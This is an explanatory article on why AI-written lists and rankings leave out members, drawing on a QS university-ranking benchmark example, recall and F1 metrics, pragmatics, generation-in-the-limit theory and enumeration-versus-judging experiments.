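# Missing items in lists and rankings written by AI models

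## What counts as a missing item in a list or ranking

Chatbots and other systems built on large language models answer many questions with a list, such as the firms in an industry, the drugs for a disease, or the ten best universities for a subject. These lists often leave out items that belong on them but still read as if they were complete. Such omissions are harder to detect than made-up items, the better-known error. Looking up each entry can expose a false one but doesn't show what is missing, and every sentence of an incomplete answer may be true.

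*DeepSearchQA* (2026), a page of test results from OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many AI models, gives an example. A model that could search the web had to name every university that met three conditions in the 2021 rankings by QS, a British company that ranks universities. Each university had to be in the top 20 of the world ranking, the top 10 of the US ranking and the world top 10 for arts and humanities. Five universities qualify, but the model named only Harvard and Yale and added "Confidence: 55%".

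The published ranks confirm the list of five. QS (2021) released the US ranking in May of that year and announced its leading places in a separate notice. The arts and humanities ranks also come from QS, and PR Newswire (2021) carried a table of the 2021 and 2022 world ranks.

| University | World | United States | Arts and humanities | In the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 19 | 7 | 10 | no |
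| Harvard | 3 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Princeton | 12 | 8 | 8 | no |
| Stanford | 2 | 2 | 6 | no |
| Yale | 17 | 6 | 4 (tied) | yes |

Stanford clearly belongs, since it ranks second in the world and second in the United States. Berkeley, UCLA and New York University nearly belong, because they are in both top tens and fail only on the world ranking.

### Recall, precision, F1 and the complete-answer rate

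To score such an answer, a grader needs a reference list, an independently established full set of the correct members. Write *G* for the reference list and *S* for the set of items in the answer. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, the paper that introduced the question set OpenRouter uses, take three standard measures from the study of search engines:

- precision = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*S*|, the share of the answer's items that belong on the reference list;
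- recall = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|, the share of the reference list that the answer contains;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.

Both universities in the answer are correct, so precision is 2/2 = 1.0. Two of the five correct universities appear, so recall is 2/5 = 0.4. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. An ordinary average would be 0.70, but the harmonic mean stays closer to the lower figure, which also makes it hard to raise F1 by padding the answer. An answer that listed all 20 universities in the world ranking would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.25, so its F1 would be 0.40, lower than that of the two-name answer.

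OpenRouter grades more strictly. A response earns a point only if it contains every expected item and no unsupported extras, so the two-name answer scores zero, the same as an answer with no correct names. The complete-answer rate is the share of questions that earn the point. In the best configuration on OpenRouter's page, the model gave complete answers to 574 of 745 questions, or 77.0%. This rate can differ greatly from F1. A system that finds nine of ten members on every question and never adds a wrong one has an average F1 of about 0.95 but a complete-answer rate of zero. F1 is the fairer measure for a user who wants most of a list, but the complete-answer rate is more relevant to someone who has to notify every supplier of a faulty part.

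Gupta and colleagues also sort answers into four classes: fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct, and correct with extraneous items. The Harvard and Yale answer is partially correct, but so is an answer with two right names and six wrong ones. The size of this class therefore doesn't show how often a model's only fault was leaving something out, though high precision combined with low recall does.

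A user can estimate precision by checking the items in an answer one at a time. To calculate recall, they would also need to know the size of the full set, and the full set is what they were asking for. Establishing that set takes work even for graders. Gupta and colleagues had three reviewers research each question without seeing the proposed answer, compared the results, and discarded questions that proved ambiguous. They also tied the questions to a date or a fixed source so that the correct set would not change. Nobody can compute recall for a question about "the best universities in America" that names no ranking or criterion, because it has no reference list, though a reader may still object that a favourite is absent.

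Columbia, Princeton and Stanford are unflagged omissions, meaning that they are missing from a list that should contain every member, and nothing in the answer indicates that members may be missing or which ones. The line "Confidence: 55%" doesn't indicate this, because a percentage attached to a whole answer only lowers trust in the names given, Harvard and Yale, which are both correct. The opening words, "Using the QS 2021 lists I could verify", are closer to a caveat, since a careful reader might gather that one of the three rankings remained unchecked. But that reader would expect extra universities rather than missing ones, because each ranking is a condition, and ignoring a condition can only add universities to the list.

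### Exhaustive and selective lists

Whether a missing item is an error depends on the kind of list. A list is exhaustive if the user asks for every member of a category or the answer presents the list as complete. A selective list gives some good examples and isn't presented as complete.

The wording of a question often leaves open whether the user wants some of the items or all of them. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *Studies on the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, give the example "Where do they sell Italian newspapers in Amsterdam?" An Italian tourist who wants news from home needs one shop, preferably nearby. A businesswoman who plans to distribute foreign newspapers in the city needs to know every shop that already sells them. Linguists call the tourist's question "mention-some" and the businesswoman's "mention-all".

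In Groenendijk and Stokhof's theory, the mention-all reading is the basic one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the example of a dinner party. If Paul and Nina are coming and nobody else is, the question "Who is coming?" picks out the proposition that *only* Paul and Nina are coming. The tourist's question fits this theory less well. The name of a single shop could be treated as a partial answer that happens to suffice, but Groenendijk and Stokhof saw a difficulty. "Not in the drawer" is a true partial answer to "Where is a pen?", yet it doesn't help someone who needs a pen. They worked out a second account that builds the mention-some reading into the meaning of the question, though they doubted that it could solve everything. When the choice between the two readings depends on the asker's purpose, an AI model has to infer that purpose, often from a single typed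 line.

Readers take a bare list as complete even when nothing labels it that way. The usual explanation goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed that people in conversation expect one another to be cooperative, and set out this expectation as maxims. The maxims of quantity require a speaker to give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more. Grice compares this to mending a car: if the job needs four screws, the helper should hand over four, rather than two or six. Because hearers expect this, they draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves unsaid.

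Geurts, in *Quantity Implicatures*, applies the reasoning to a plain list. Someone asks who is coming to a meeting and hears "Albinoni, Boccherini, and Corelli." If the speaker had thought that a fourth person was coming, the speaker would have mentioned it, so the hearer can infer that the speaker knows of no one else. To conclude that no one else is coming, the hearer must also assume that the speaker is well informed. Geurts quotes John Stuart Mill making the same reservation in 1865. "I saw some of your children to-day" suggests that the speaker did not see them all, but only if the speaker must have known whether those were all.

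A reader of a model's list assumes, without noticing, that the system would have listed more members if it had the information, and that it was in a position to have it. Either assumption can be false. People can signal that they lack information. In another of Grice's examples, a man planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is plainly vague, so he infers that the speaker does not know the town. Two university names are not vague in this way. Grice covered this kind of case too, in which a speaker quietly violates a maxim and risks misleading the hearer. He also observed that a speaker can cancel an unwanted inference by adding a clause, and Xiang's *Mention-some readings of questions* gives an example for an incomplete list of party guests: "I'm not sure who else did." A similar clause would have flagged the three omissions in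 the QS answer. Geurts and Xiang argue from invented exchanges between people, so their work explains why a chatbot user would read a list as complete, but it does not measure how many users do.

A sensible objection is that much of what an answer leaves out helps the reader, because most people who ask for a list have only a casual interest in the subject. A driver who asks where to buy petrol doesn't need a survey of the local fuel market, and a chatbot that answered every request for a restaurant with four hundred names would be a poor one. Grice thought that too much information could confuse hearers, because they look for some point in the excess.

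The reply is right about selective lists. Leaving something out is no error when the user asked for examples, or when any member would serve the purpose and the answer does not present its choice as the whole set. But the QS question set three exact conditions and asked for the schools in alphabetical order, which would be an odd request for a few suggestions. Xiang's examples also limit where the reply applies. Suppose that John, Mary and Sue are all eligible to chair a committee, and someone asks who can chair it. "John" is acceptable as a suggestion, but "John and Mary", with nothing added, leads the hearer to conclude that Sue cannot. Naming several members and stopping, as an answer with seven of twelve does, suggests that the list is complete, even where one name would have been enough.

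How a list is presented can also determine whether an absent item counts as missing. If a user asks for a few museums and the model heads its list "The museums in the city", it has presented the list as exhaustive, so any museum left out is an omission.

### How an item goes missing

An item can go missing at any stage from the model's training text to the last line of its answer, and it helps to go through these stages in order.

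A list can have members that the model has never learned. Gupta and colleagues mention the current membership of the UK Parliament's Science and Technology Committee as a list that keeps changing. If a politician joined the committee after the developers collected the training text, a model answering without a search has no source for the name.

Models omit other members that they have learned but fail to recall. Enumerating, or listing a set's members from a description of the set, is a different task from judging whether a named candidate belongs. Suppose a model leaves Princeton out when a user requests QS's world top 20 for 2021, then correctly answers "yes" when asked whether Princeton was in it. The model could use the information for judging but did not recall it when enumerating.

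A model with web access may miss an item because its searches don't find it. OpenRouter explains the failure in the QS run this way, saying that the model never ran a separate search for the US top 10. Presumably the model then left out the universities whose US rank it had not confirmed. A model may also find the right document but be unable to open it. Gupta and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, found an Excel file that supposedly held all the airport rankings needed to answer a question, reported that it could not open the file, and stopped.

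A model can also find an item and still leave it out of the answer. For example, a search agent, a model that runs its own searches over several steps, might read early on that Stanford ranked sixth in arts and humanities, then read forty more pages and omit Stanford from its final list. Some lists require an agent to combine hundreds of sources, none of which contains the whole set, so it can lose an item it has found at many different steps.

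A wrong criterion can exclude an item that belongs in the list. Columbia was tenth in arts and humanities, so a filter that keeps ranks 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 10 removes it, even though every fact the model gathered about Columbia was correct.

The last cause is merging separate items into one. An agent that collects names from many pages has to recognise when two names refer to the same thing, or its list fills up with duplicates, but it can match names too loosely. For example, QS ranks the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of California, Los Angeles, fourth and fifth in the United States, and an agent that matches on "University of California" would combine them into one entry.

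Any of the six failures can leave the same item out of the answer. Gupta and colleagues score only the final list, which they acknowledge treats the agent as a black box. In the QS case, we can identify the cause because OpenRouter published an account of the searches. The cause matters because another search may supply the new committee member or the unread US ranking, but it won't add Columbia to the list until the filter is corrected.

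### Why rankings are a special case

A top-ten list leaves out nearly everything, but it should include every item that ranks in the top ten. Calling ten universities the top ten implies that no other university outranks any of them, so omitting the third-ranked university is an error, but omitting the eleventh is not.

When a model leaves an item out of a ranking and renumbers the rest, every item below the gap gets the wrong rank. The top ten in QS's 2021 arts and humanities ranking were Oxford, Harvard, Cambridge, Berkeley and Yale (tied for fourth), Stanford, New York University, Princeton, UCLA and Columbia. If a model leaves out Harvard and renumbers the list, Cambridge moves up to second, Berkeley and Yale tie for third, and each university after them moves up one place, with the real eleventh now in tenth. Nine of the ten names are still correct, so precision, recall and F1 are all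 0.9, even though only Oxford has the correct rank.

More generally, if there are no ties, dropping the item at true rank *r* from a top-*k* list moves *k* − *r* items up one place and lets in one item that does not belong. An omission near the top therefore changes the order most, while an omission at the bottom only replaces one item with another. Precision stayed perfect in the Harvard and Yale answer, but in a ranking of fixed length it has to fall along with recall, because an incorrect item fills the open place.

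A ranking can be wrong even when the model has found every candidate. Gupta and colleagues report that Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, asked which of certain EU countries transported the least freight, identified every country that met the conditions but put them in the wrong order after estimating tonnages it could not find. If the list has a cut-off, an ordering error can also cause an omission. For example, a wrong estimate that moves the tenth item down to eleventh removes it from the top ten.

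Numbering doesn't help the reader notice a missing item in a newly written list, because the list runs from 1 to 10 whatever it lacks. Published rankings, however, can have gaps. When QS (2021) removes an institution after publication, the others keep their positions, and "a gap may appear in the ranks". The table that PR Newswire carried lists the world top 20 for 2022 with each university's 2021 rank alongside. Those older ranks include every number from 1 to 20 except 18, so a reader can tell that a university from the previous year's top 20 has dropped out, even without knowing its name. Renumbering the older ranks to close the gap would have removed that clue.

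## Theory: how lists are generated and why they end too soon

### How a model writes a list

A language model writes a list from beginning to end, one item at a time, and after each item it either adds another or stops. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, express this as a product of probabilities. If *e*₁, *e*₂, … *e*ₖ are the items in the order in which the model writes them, the probability of producing exactly that list is

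P(*e*₁) × P(*e*₂ | *e*₁) × … × P(*e*ₖ | *e*₁ … *e*ₖ₋₁) × P(stop | *e*₁ … *e*ₖ).

The vertical bar means "given", and every term also depends on the user's request. The last term is the probability of stopping, and each of the others is the probability of the next item. At each step, the probabilities of stopping and of all possible next items add up to one, so anything that makes stopping more likely leaves less probability for the items not yet written. The model often makes this choice by writing a single mark, either a comma or line break that leads to another item or an end marker that closes the list.

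*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) examines how two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, pick the next item in a list. Yan and Jia asked the models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and analysed the cases in which all three answers were right. These models pass text through a stack of layers, which together score every possible next word. Yan and Jia found that at every step the middle and later layers raise the scores of all three answers, including any already given. Layers near the end of the stack then lower the scores of the answers already given, so a new one scores highest. If longer lists work the same way, an item that belongs on the list can score well at every step and still be left out, because something else scores higher each time until the list ends. Yan and Jia fixed the length at three, so their experiment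 doesn't show what makes a model end a list.

Nothing in this process compares the list with the full set. The model has only the request and the items so far, and it can't go back to insert a name. The QS question required alphabetical order, so a model that had written "Yale" could no longer add Columbia, Princeton or Stanford in the right place. A model that reasons before answering can draft candidates, test them and look for more. But the draft is also a list, and the model can stop adding to it before it is complete.

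Why models stop too early is less settled. Many lists in ordinary writing are selective, so a model trained to imitate writing may learn to stop when a list looks finished, for example at ten items, even if items are missing. Another possible reason is that the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot rewards short answers. Chen and colleagues found evidence against this in one 7-billion-parameter model, whose raw version wrote longer lists than the chatbot version but no more accurate ones.

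### The arithmetic of long lists

A model that rarely omits any particular item will still often leave a long list incomplete. Suppose a model includes each of 20 items independently with probability 0.95. The probability that all 20 appear is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Another 38% of answers lack exactly one item and 26% lack two or more, although average recall is still 95%.

| Members in the set | Complete if each has probability 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
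|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |

To list all 20 members of a set nine times out of ten, the model must include each member with a probability of about 0.995. Obscure members make this harder. If 19 members have a probability of 0.99 and the twentieth has 0.30, the average is slightly above 0.95, but the list is complete only 25% of the time.

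The independence assumption is convenient but often false, because a single cause can remove several items. Suppose the 20 members are spread over four web pages, five to a page, and a search agent reads each page with probability 0.95. Each member still has a 95% chance of appearing, but the whole list is now complete 81% of the time, and an incomplete list is missing at least five members. Clustering therefore makes complete lists more common but each failure larger. Conversely, a model that always writes 19 of the 20 members, leaving out one at random each time, also includes each member 95% of the time but never gives a complete list.

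Early stopping makes omissions strongly correlated, because every item after the stop is missing. If a model lists 20 members in a fixed order and has a 5% chance of stopping after each one, it reaches the twentieth in 38% of its answers, almost the same complete-answer rate as in the independent case. But its answers average fewer than 13 items, so average recall is 64% instead of 95%.

Asking a model again helps less when its answers tend to omit the same members. If omissions are independent and each member is missing from 5% of answers, merging two answers reduces that to 0.25%, and a merged list of 20 is complete 95% of the time. But a member the model never learned will be missing from every answer, however many times the question is repeated.

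### How scoring affects where a list stops

Developers train and choose models partly by their scores, so a scoring rule that favours short lists could produce models that write short lists. Suppose a set is known to have ten members, and a model has nine that are certainly right and a tenth candidate that belongs with probability *q*. The table compares the expected scores with and without the tenth candidate.

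| Measure | Leave it out | Include it, *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.4 | *q* = 0.6 | Including it pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | never |
| F1 | 0.947 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | *q* is above 0.474 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | always |

Suppose a model is certain of nine names and thinks a tenth candidate belongs with probability *q*. Under precision, adding the candidate can only lower the score, because the nine names alone already score 1. Under an all-or-nothing grade, adding it can only help if the set is known to have ten members, because nine names would score zero. If the set might have only nine members, the list is right with probability 1 − *q* without the candidate and *q* with it, so leaving it out is better whenever *q* is below 0.5.

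The F1 threshold in the table, 0.474, is half of 0.947, which follows from a general result. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a system with accurate probabilities maximises F1 by including an item only if its probability is at least half the best F1 the system can achieve. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) explains that if the items are independent, the best answer always consists of the most probable ones, so the system only has to decide where to stop.

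Whether an item should be listed then depends on the other candidates. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a probability of 0.1 belongs in the answer if it is the most probable candidate. Among many candidates with a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold for inclusion is 1/3, so the same item should be left out. The higher the probabilities a model assigns to the main members of a category, the higher the probability an obscure member needs to be included.

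A shorter list can score better even when it omits many members. If ten items certainly belong and ten more each have an independent 40% chance of belonging, the full list has fourteen members on average. Naming only the ten certain items gives an expected F1 of about 0.84, against 0.82 for naming all twenty. The short list also has perfect precision and is the single most likely set to be exactly right. It therefore does better on all three measures while omitting about four of fourteen members, and adding a note that members may be missing would not improve any of these scores.

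F1 sometimes favours long lists. Lipton and colleagues also proved that a system with no information to tell the candidates apart maximises its expected F1 by including all of them. The incentive to maximise F1 also can't explain every omission. A model that maximised expected F1 would list every item it gave more than a 50% chance of belonging, but Chen and colleagues found that models often fail to list members they accept when asked about them one at a time. A strong penalty for wrong items could cause this, and so could a failure to retrieve the member while writing. The mathematics shows which answer scores best, but not how far training has moved any real model towards it.

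### Validity and breadth in the limit

A separate body of theory concerns whether a system that avoids wrong outputs must leave out right ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study this as a game between an adversary and an algorithm. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, and the algorithm has a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string in it eventually appears. After each reveal, the algorithm must output a string that the adversary hasn't yet shown. It gets no feedback on whether its outputs are correct. The algorithm generates in the limit if, from some step on, every output is an unseen string from the target.

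Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm can do this for every such list of candidates. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that the seemingly similar task of naming the target is impossible for most interesting collections of languages. Generating is easier because the algorithm can choose strings that belong to more than one candidate. Suppose that one candidate contains all strings, another contains only strings of even length, and every string so far has had even length. Another even-length string is correct in both cases, so the algorithm can output one without knowing which language is the target. If the target is the larger language, an algorithm that keeps doing this leaves out every odd-length string until the adversary reveals one.

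With infinitely many candidate languages, the algorithm may never stop narrowing its choice. It keeps a chain of candidates, each contained in the one before, and moves to smaller ones over time. Its outputs become reliable, but they may cover a vanishing share of the target. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that outputs only new powers of 10 when the target is the set of positive integers. The generator is never wrong, but it leaves out almost all of the target. Researchers call avoiding wrong outputs validity and covering right ones breadth.

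How much consistency and breadth conflict depends on how much breadth is required. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) requires full breadth. The algorithm trains on random samples from the target. It is consistent if the probability that it can output anything invalid or already seen falls to zero as the number of samples grows. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen member rises to one. The paper proves that no generator that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time can have both properties for a collection in which naming the target is impossible. The proof uses the fact that one can always work out whether such a generator could output a given string. If its possible outputs matched the target exactly, an observer could compare them with the candidates and name the target, which Gold and Angluin had shown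 to be impossible for such collections.

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, also studied whether the trade-off is necessary and reached a similar negative result for the adversarial game. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that the obstacle remains for generators that eventually settle on a fixed set of outputs, even if they are allowed to miss finitely many strings. But if the algorithm also sees negative examples, meaning strings labelled as outside the target, it can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that the feedback chatbots receive after their initial training could provide such examples.

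In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) looked for an algorithm that outputs a fixed share of the target language's strings instead of all of them. They put the strings in order and measured what fraction of the first *n* the algorithm ever outputs as *n* grows. The lower density is the lowest value that this fraction keeps coming close to, however large *n* becomes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm can have a lower density of zero, but Kleinberg and Wei found one that guarantees at least 1/8. They later raised the guarantee to 1/2, the best possible, and Cai and colleagues then gave a much simpler proof.

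The figure of 1/2 comes from a rule of the game, which gives the algorithm credit for a string only if it outputs it before the adversary does. The adversary can keep taking the earliest string still available, so even an algorithm that knows the target gets only about every other one. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a cautious system must miss half of what it knows. Cai and colleagues show that an algorithm making random choices can guarantee 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, if the adversary has to fix its order without seeing the algorithm's outputs. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, point out that the ceiling disappears if the algorithm may repeat what it has seen. It can then copy the adversary and, when the adversary reveals the whole language, achieve perfect precision and recall.

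Allowing occasional mistakes can also increase breadth. In Strauss and colleagues' setting, the adversary may permanently hide part of the target. If it reveals 10% of the strings, an algorithm that must eventually stop making errors can guarantee only 5% recall. An algorithm that guesses blindly at increasingly long intervals, such as at steps 2, 4, 8 and 16, can guarantee 90%, and its error rate still falls towards zero. But *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for some collections, a higher error rate does not increase breadth.

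A high overall density can still hide local gaps. For example, removing a block of about *k* numbers starting at 2*ᵏ* from the positive integers, for every *k*, leaves a set with density 1 whose gaps grow without limit. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) calls large regions with few or no outputs "sparse holes" and proves that, for some collections, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave them. A later paper, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026), works out the best possible local coverage. When the strings lie along a line, one generator can achieve the best result for every possible target. When two or more coordinates describe each string, as in the numerical maps of meaning that language models use, a generator that does best for one target may have to do worse for another.

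None of these theorems limits how complete a list of 20 drugs or 50 firms can be. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume infinite languages because an algorithm would run out of new strings in a finite one. Omitting a finite number of strings doesn't change density, so a generator could leave out the 20 most important ones and keep the same score. If the training data contain every member of a finite set, a system can give the whole list by storing and repeating them. Chatbots fail for reasons the theorems don't cover, such as gaps in their training data or failures of recall. The negative results also describe the worst case for a learner that sees only positive examples, and developers don't train chatbots that way.

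The theory shows that correct outputs are no evidence of coverage, since a system can be right every time and still leave out nearly everything. It also suggests why borderline members might be the ones left out. When a system has to infer the limits of a category from examples, a member that belongs under only some plausible readings is a riskier answer than one that belongs under all of them. Sparse holes also suggest, though only by analogy, that average coverage can be misleading. For example, a list with 95% of a country's museums could still lack every museum in one province.

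### Why omissions are harder to audit than wrong inclusions

A reviewer can look up Harvard's ranks because the QS answer names Harvard, but must first think of Stanford to notice that it is missing. Coming up with names that belong on the list is the task the model just failed at.

Chen and colleagues make the argument precise by assuming that the reviewer can ask a perfect judge whether any given candidate belongs on the list. If there are 1,000 possible candidates and the list names 20, checking the listed entries takes 20 questions. Proving that nothing is missing takes another 980, because after 979 answers of "no" the last candidate could still belong. For an open category, such as the words that can express a given meaning, the reviewer can't write down all the candidates to ask about. These limits apply to people as much as to machines, but only to proving that a list is complete.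 A reviewer may still notice an omission, as a local resident might see that a list of museums lacks the one on her street.

Some outside information makes the task easier. If QS announced that five universities met the three conditions, a reviewer would know that an answer with two names lacked at least three, but would still have to search for the missing ones. When the pool of candidates is small and known, such as the top 20 universities in the world ranking, the reviewer can check them all.

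The imbalance affects any review that only deletes errors. Suppose a set has ten members and a draft lists seven of them along with three wrong items, so precision and recall are both 0.7. A perfect reviewer who deletes the wrong items raises precision to 1.0, but recall stays at 0.7 however many times they repeat the review. The final list looks cleaner than the draft, but it still omits three members. A fallible reviewer may also delete a real member, which lowers recall. Asking the reviewer to add items could help, but each addition may be wrong, and the models that Chen and colleagues tested were much better at removing planted errors than at restoring deleted members.

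## Experiments without search: models recognise members they fail to list

A model that answers without searching the web can use only what it learned in training and what the user has typed. Experiments without search can therefore study listing on its own, because a missing item can't be caused by a search engine or an unread page. Some of these experiments put every candidate in the request, so the model doesn't need to remember anything.

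### Listing and judging the same words

Chen and colleagues gave models lists of 15 ordinary English words and asked which ones satisfied a spelling rule. They used four rules: the word contains a double letter, has at least eight letters, contains "th", or ends in "s". A few lines of code can check each rule, so the reference list is certain to be complete. On average, about five of the 15 words qualified.

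Each model did the task in two ways on 240 lists. To test enumerating, the researchers showed it all 15 words in a list and asked it to write out the ones that satisfied the rule. To test judging, they showed it one word at a time and asked for a yes or a no. They repeated the experiment with whole numbers and four arithmetic rules (even, divisible by three, above 50, prime). The main comparison used four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. Sizes are in billions of parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), and scores are F1.

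| Model | Words: enumerating | Words: judging | Numbers: enumerating | Numbers: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.660 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.699 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.978 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | 0.787 | 1.000 |

Larger models were better at listing members, but they still listed them less well than they judged them. On the word lists, the gap fell from 0.34 in the smallest model to 0.25 in the next, then settled at about 0.29 in the larger ones. Among models from other developers, the gap was 0.34 for Microsoft's Phi-4, 0.13 and 0.19 for two Llama models, and only 0.04 for Mistral-7B. Listing scores also depended heavily on the rule. The 72B model scored 0.73 when it listed words of eight or more letters and 0.32 when it listed words ending in "s".

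The word scores alone are weak evidence that models recognise members they fail to list, because the judging score of 0.77 is also fairly low. Spelling rules are probably hard for language models because they process text in chunks that often span several letters. The number lists are stronger evidence. Two of the four models judged every number correctly when given it alone, so they could apply the rules, but they scored only 0.70 and 0.79 when asked to list the numbers that qualified.

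Models also make errors when judging whether an item belongs to a set, even on tasks that look trivial. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models more than 60 million questions such as "Is apple an element of the set {pear, plum, apple, raspberry}?" The sets had three or four members. Accuracy ranged from 94.7% to 99.9%, and the mistakes depended on details that should make no difference. Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly when asked whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contained "East", then gave the wrong answer after the researchers swapped the last two suits. At an error rate of 1%, someone who checks 1,000 candidates this way should expect about ten wrong answers.

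A model's lists can be about the right length and still have a low F1. In a side experiment by Chen and colleagues, the 7B model listed an average of 5.5 words when an average of 4.9 qualified, and its F1 was 0.42. Those averages imply roughly two correct words, three wrong ones and nearly three missing. Counting the entries would not have revealed that more than half of the qualifying words were absent.

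This also weakens Chen and colleagues' claim that omission is the dominant error. On the word lists, wrong inclusions seem to have been about as common. Their evidence for the claim comes more from what happened when models reviewed a list or when a school-testing system used one.

### What makes enumerating harder

One variation tested whether the models understood the rule, separately from whether they could apply it to a list. Instead of listing the words, each model wrote a short Python function that checks whether a word satisfies the rule, and the researchers ran that function on the same 15 words. The 3B, 7B and 14B models scored 0.999, 0.978 and 0.999. The 3B model had scored 0.26 when it listed the words itself.

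Given this result, someone who wants every file name containing "th" is better off asking the model for a program than for a list. But the result applies narrowly, because the request already contained the rule and the model only had to translate it into code. No short function can identify, for example, the museums in a city or the drugs for a disease.

Another variation kept all 15 words in one request but asked for a yes or no on each. The 72B model scored 0.714 this way, almost the same as when it judged words one at a time (0.718) and far above the 0.483 it scored when it listed only the qualifying words. Nearly all of this model's drop in score therefore came from selecting which words to list. The 7B model's score dropped more from handling many words at once than from selecting. It scored 0.646 on single words, 0.471 when it labelled all 15 together, and 0.405 when it listed only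 the qualifying words.

Chen and colleagues also had the three smaller models fill in a fixed form, marking every word true or false, so that the models did not have to decide when to stop. This raised F1 by 0.09, 0.02 and 0.13, but all three models stayed well below their judging scores. Stopping early can therefore explain only part of the gap. Miscopying was part of the smallest model's trouble, since 42% of the entries in its free-form lists were not among the words it had been given, compared with 1% for the 14B model. Rewording the request also helped somewhat, but across four versions the 14B model's score ranged from 0.46 to 0.57, against 0.76 for judging.

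All of these figures come from older open models that answered without reasoning first, so they are limited evidence about current systems. Chen and colleagues ran the word lists on two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, first with reasoning switched off and then with a low level of reasoning on 120 of the lists.

| Model | Reasoning | Enumerating | Judging | Gap |
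|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | off | 0.673 | 0.932 | 0.259 |
| GPT-5.1 | low | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | off | 0.881 | 0.961 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | low | 0.964 | 0.999 | 0.035 |

Reasoning nearly closed GPT-5.1's gap, and what remained could be chance. This is probably because a model with room to draft can check each word against the rule before writing the list, which turns listing into a series of judgements. A current reasoning model is unlikely to fail at picking out words with a double letter.

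A model can only go through the candidates if it has them and a rule to apply, though. Chen and colleagues tested a harder case, in which models wrote automatic tests for short programming problems. A good set of tests accepts every correct program and rejects the faulty ones, so it defines a set of acceptable programs without listing them. GPT-5.1's tests accepted 39% of the correct programs with reasoning off and 32% with it on, a difference small enough to be chance. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 49% to 79% with reasoning on. In a breakdown of the 14B model's tests, most of those that rejected a correct program did so because the model had worked out the expected output wrongly or invented a requirement. These failures are not lapses of memory, but they show that reasoning doesn't reliably complete a set when no compact rule defines it. Chen and colleagues did not try reasoning on their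 synonym task, where the model has to think of the members itself, although that task is the closest to an ordinary request for a list.

### Answer keys with missing answers

The synonym task uses WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The model sees a definition and an example sentence and has to list every word with that meaning. Chen and colleagues used such lists as answer keys to test how well models review them. They showed models 240 keys in three versions: the original, a copy with two wrong words added, and a copy with two correct words removed. The model had to say which words to remove and which to add.

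The 7B model caught 71% of the planted wrong words but restored only 10% of the deleted ones. The 14B model caught 86% and restored 15%. Both models detected planted additions about six or seven times as often as planted omissions. The 72B model restored 38%, which lowered the ratio to 2.3, but it did so partly by adding words freely. It proposed an average of 5.5 additions to complete keys, compared with about 1.1 for the smaller models.

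WordNet lacks some real synonyms, so a reviewer who adds a valid word that WordNet doesn't have gets no credit. To address this, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review keys for 114 of the word lists, with the rule and all 15 candidates in view. It caught 94% of the planted wrong words and restored 64% of the missing ones, which is a much smaller difference. But it also changed keys that were already correct, removing words from 64% of them and adding words to 54%. Subtracting these false alarms leaves a margin of 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing words, and the 9-point margin could be due to chance.

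The subtraction is rather harsh, because restoring a particular deleted word is harder than adding any word at all, so the false-alarm rate is not quite the score a guessing reviewer would get. It is safer to conclude that GPT-5.1 often found the missing words when it could see all the candidates, but its additions were a poor guide to whether anything was missing, because it also added words to more than half of the complete keys.

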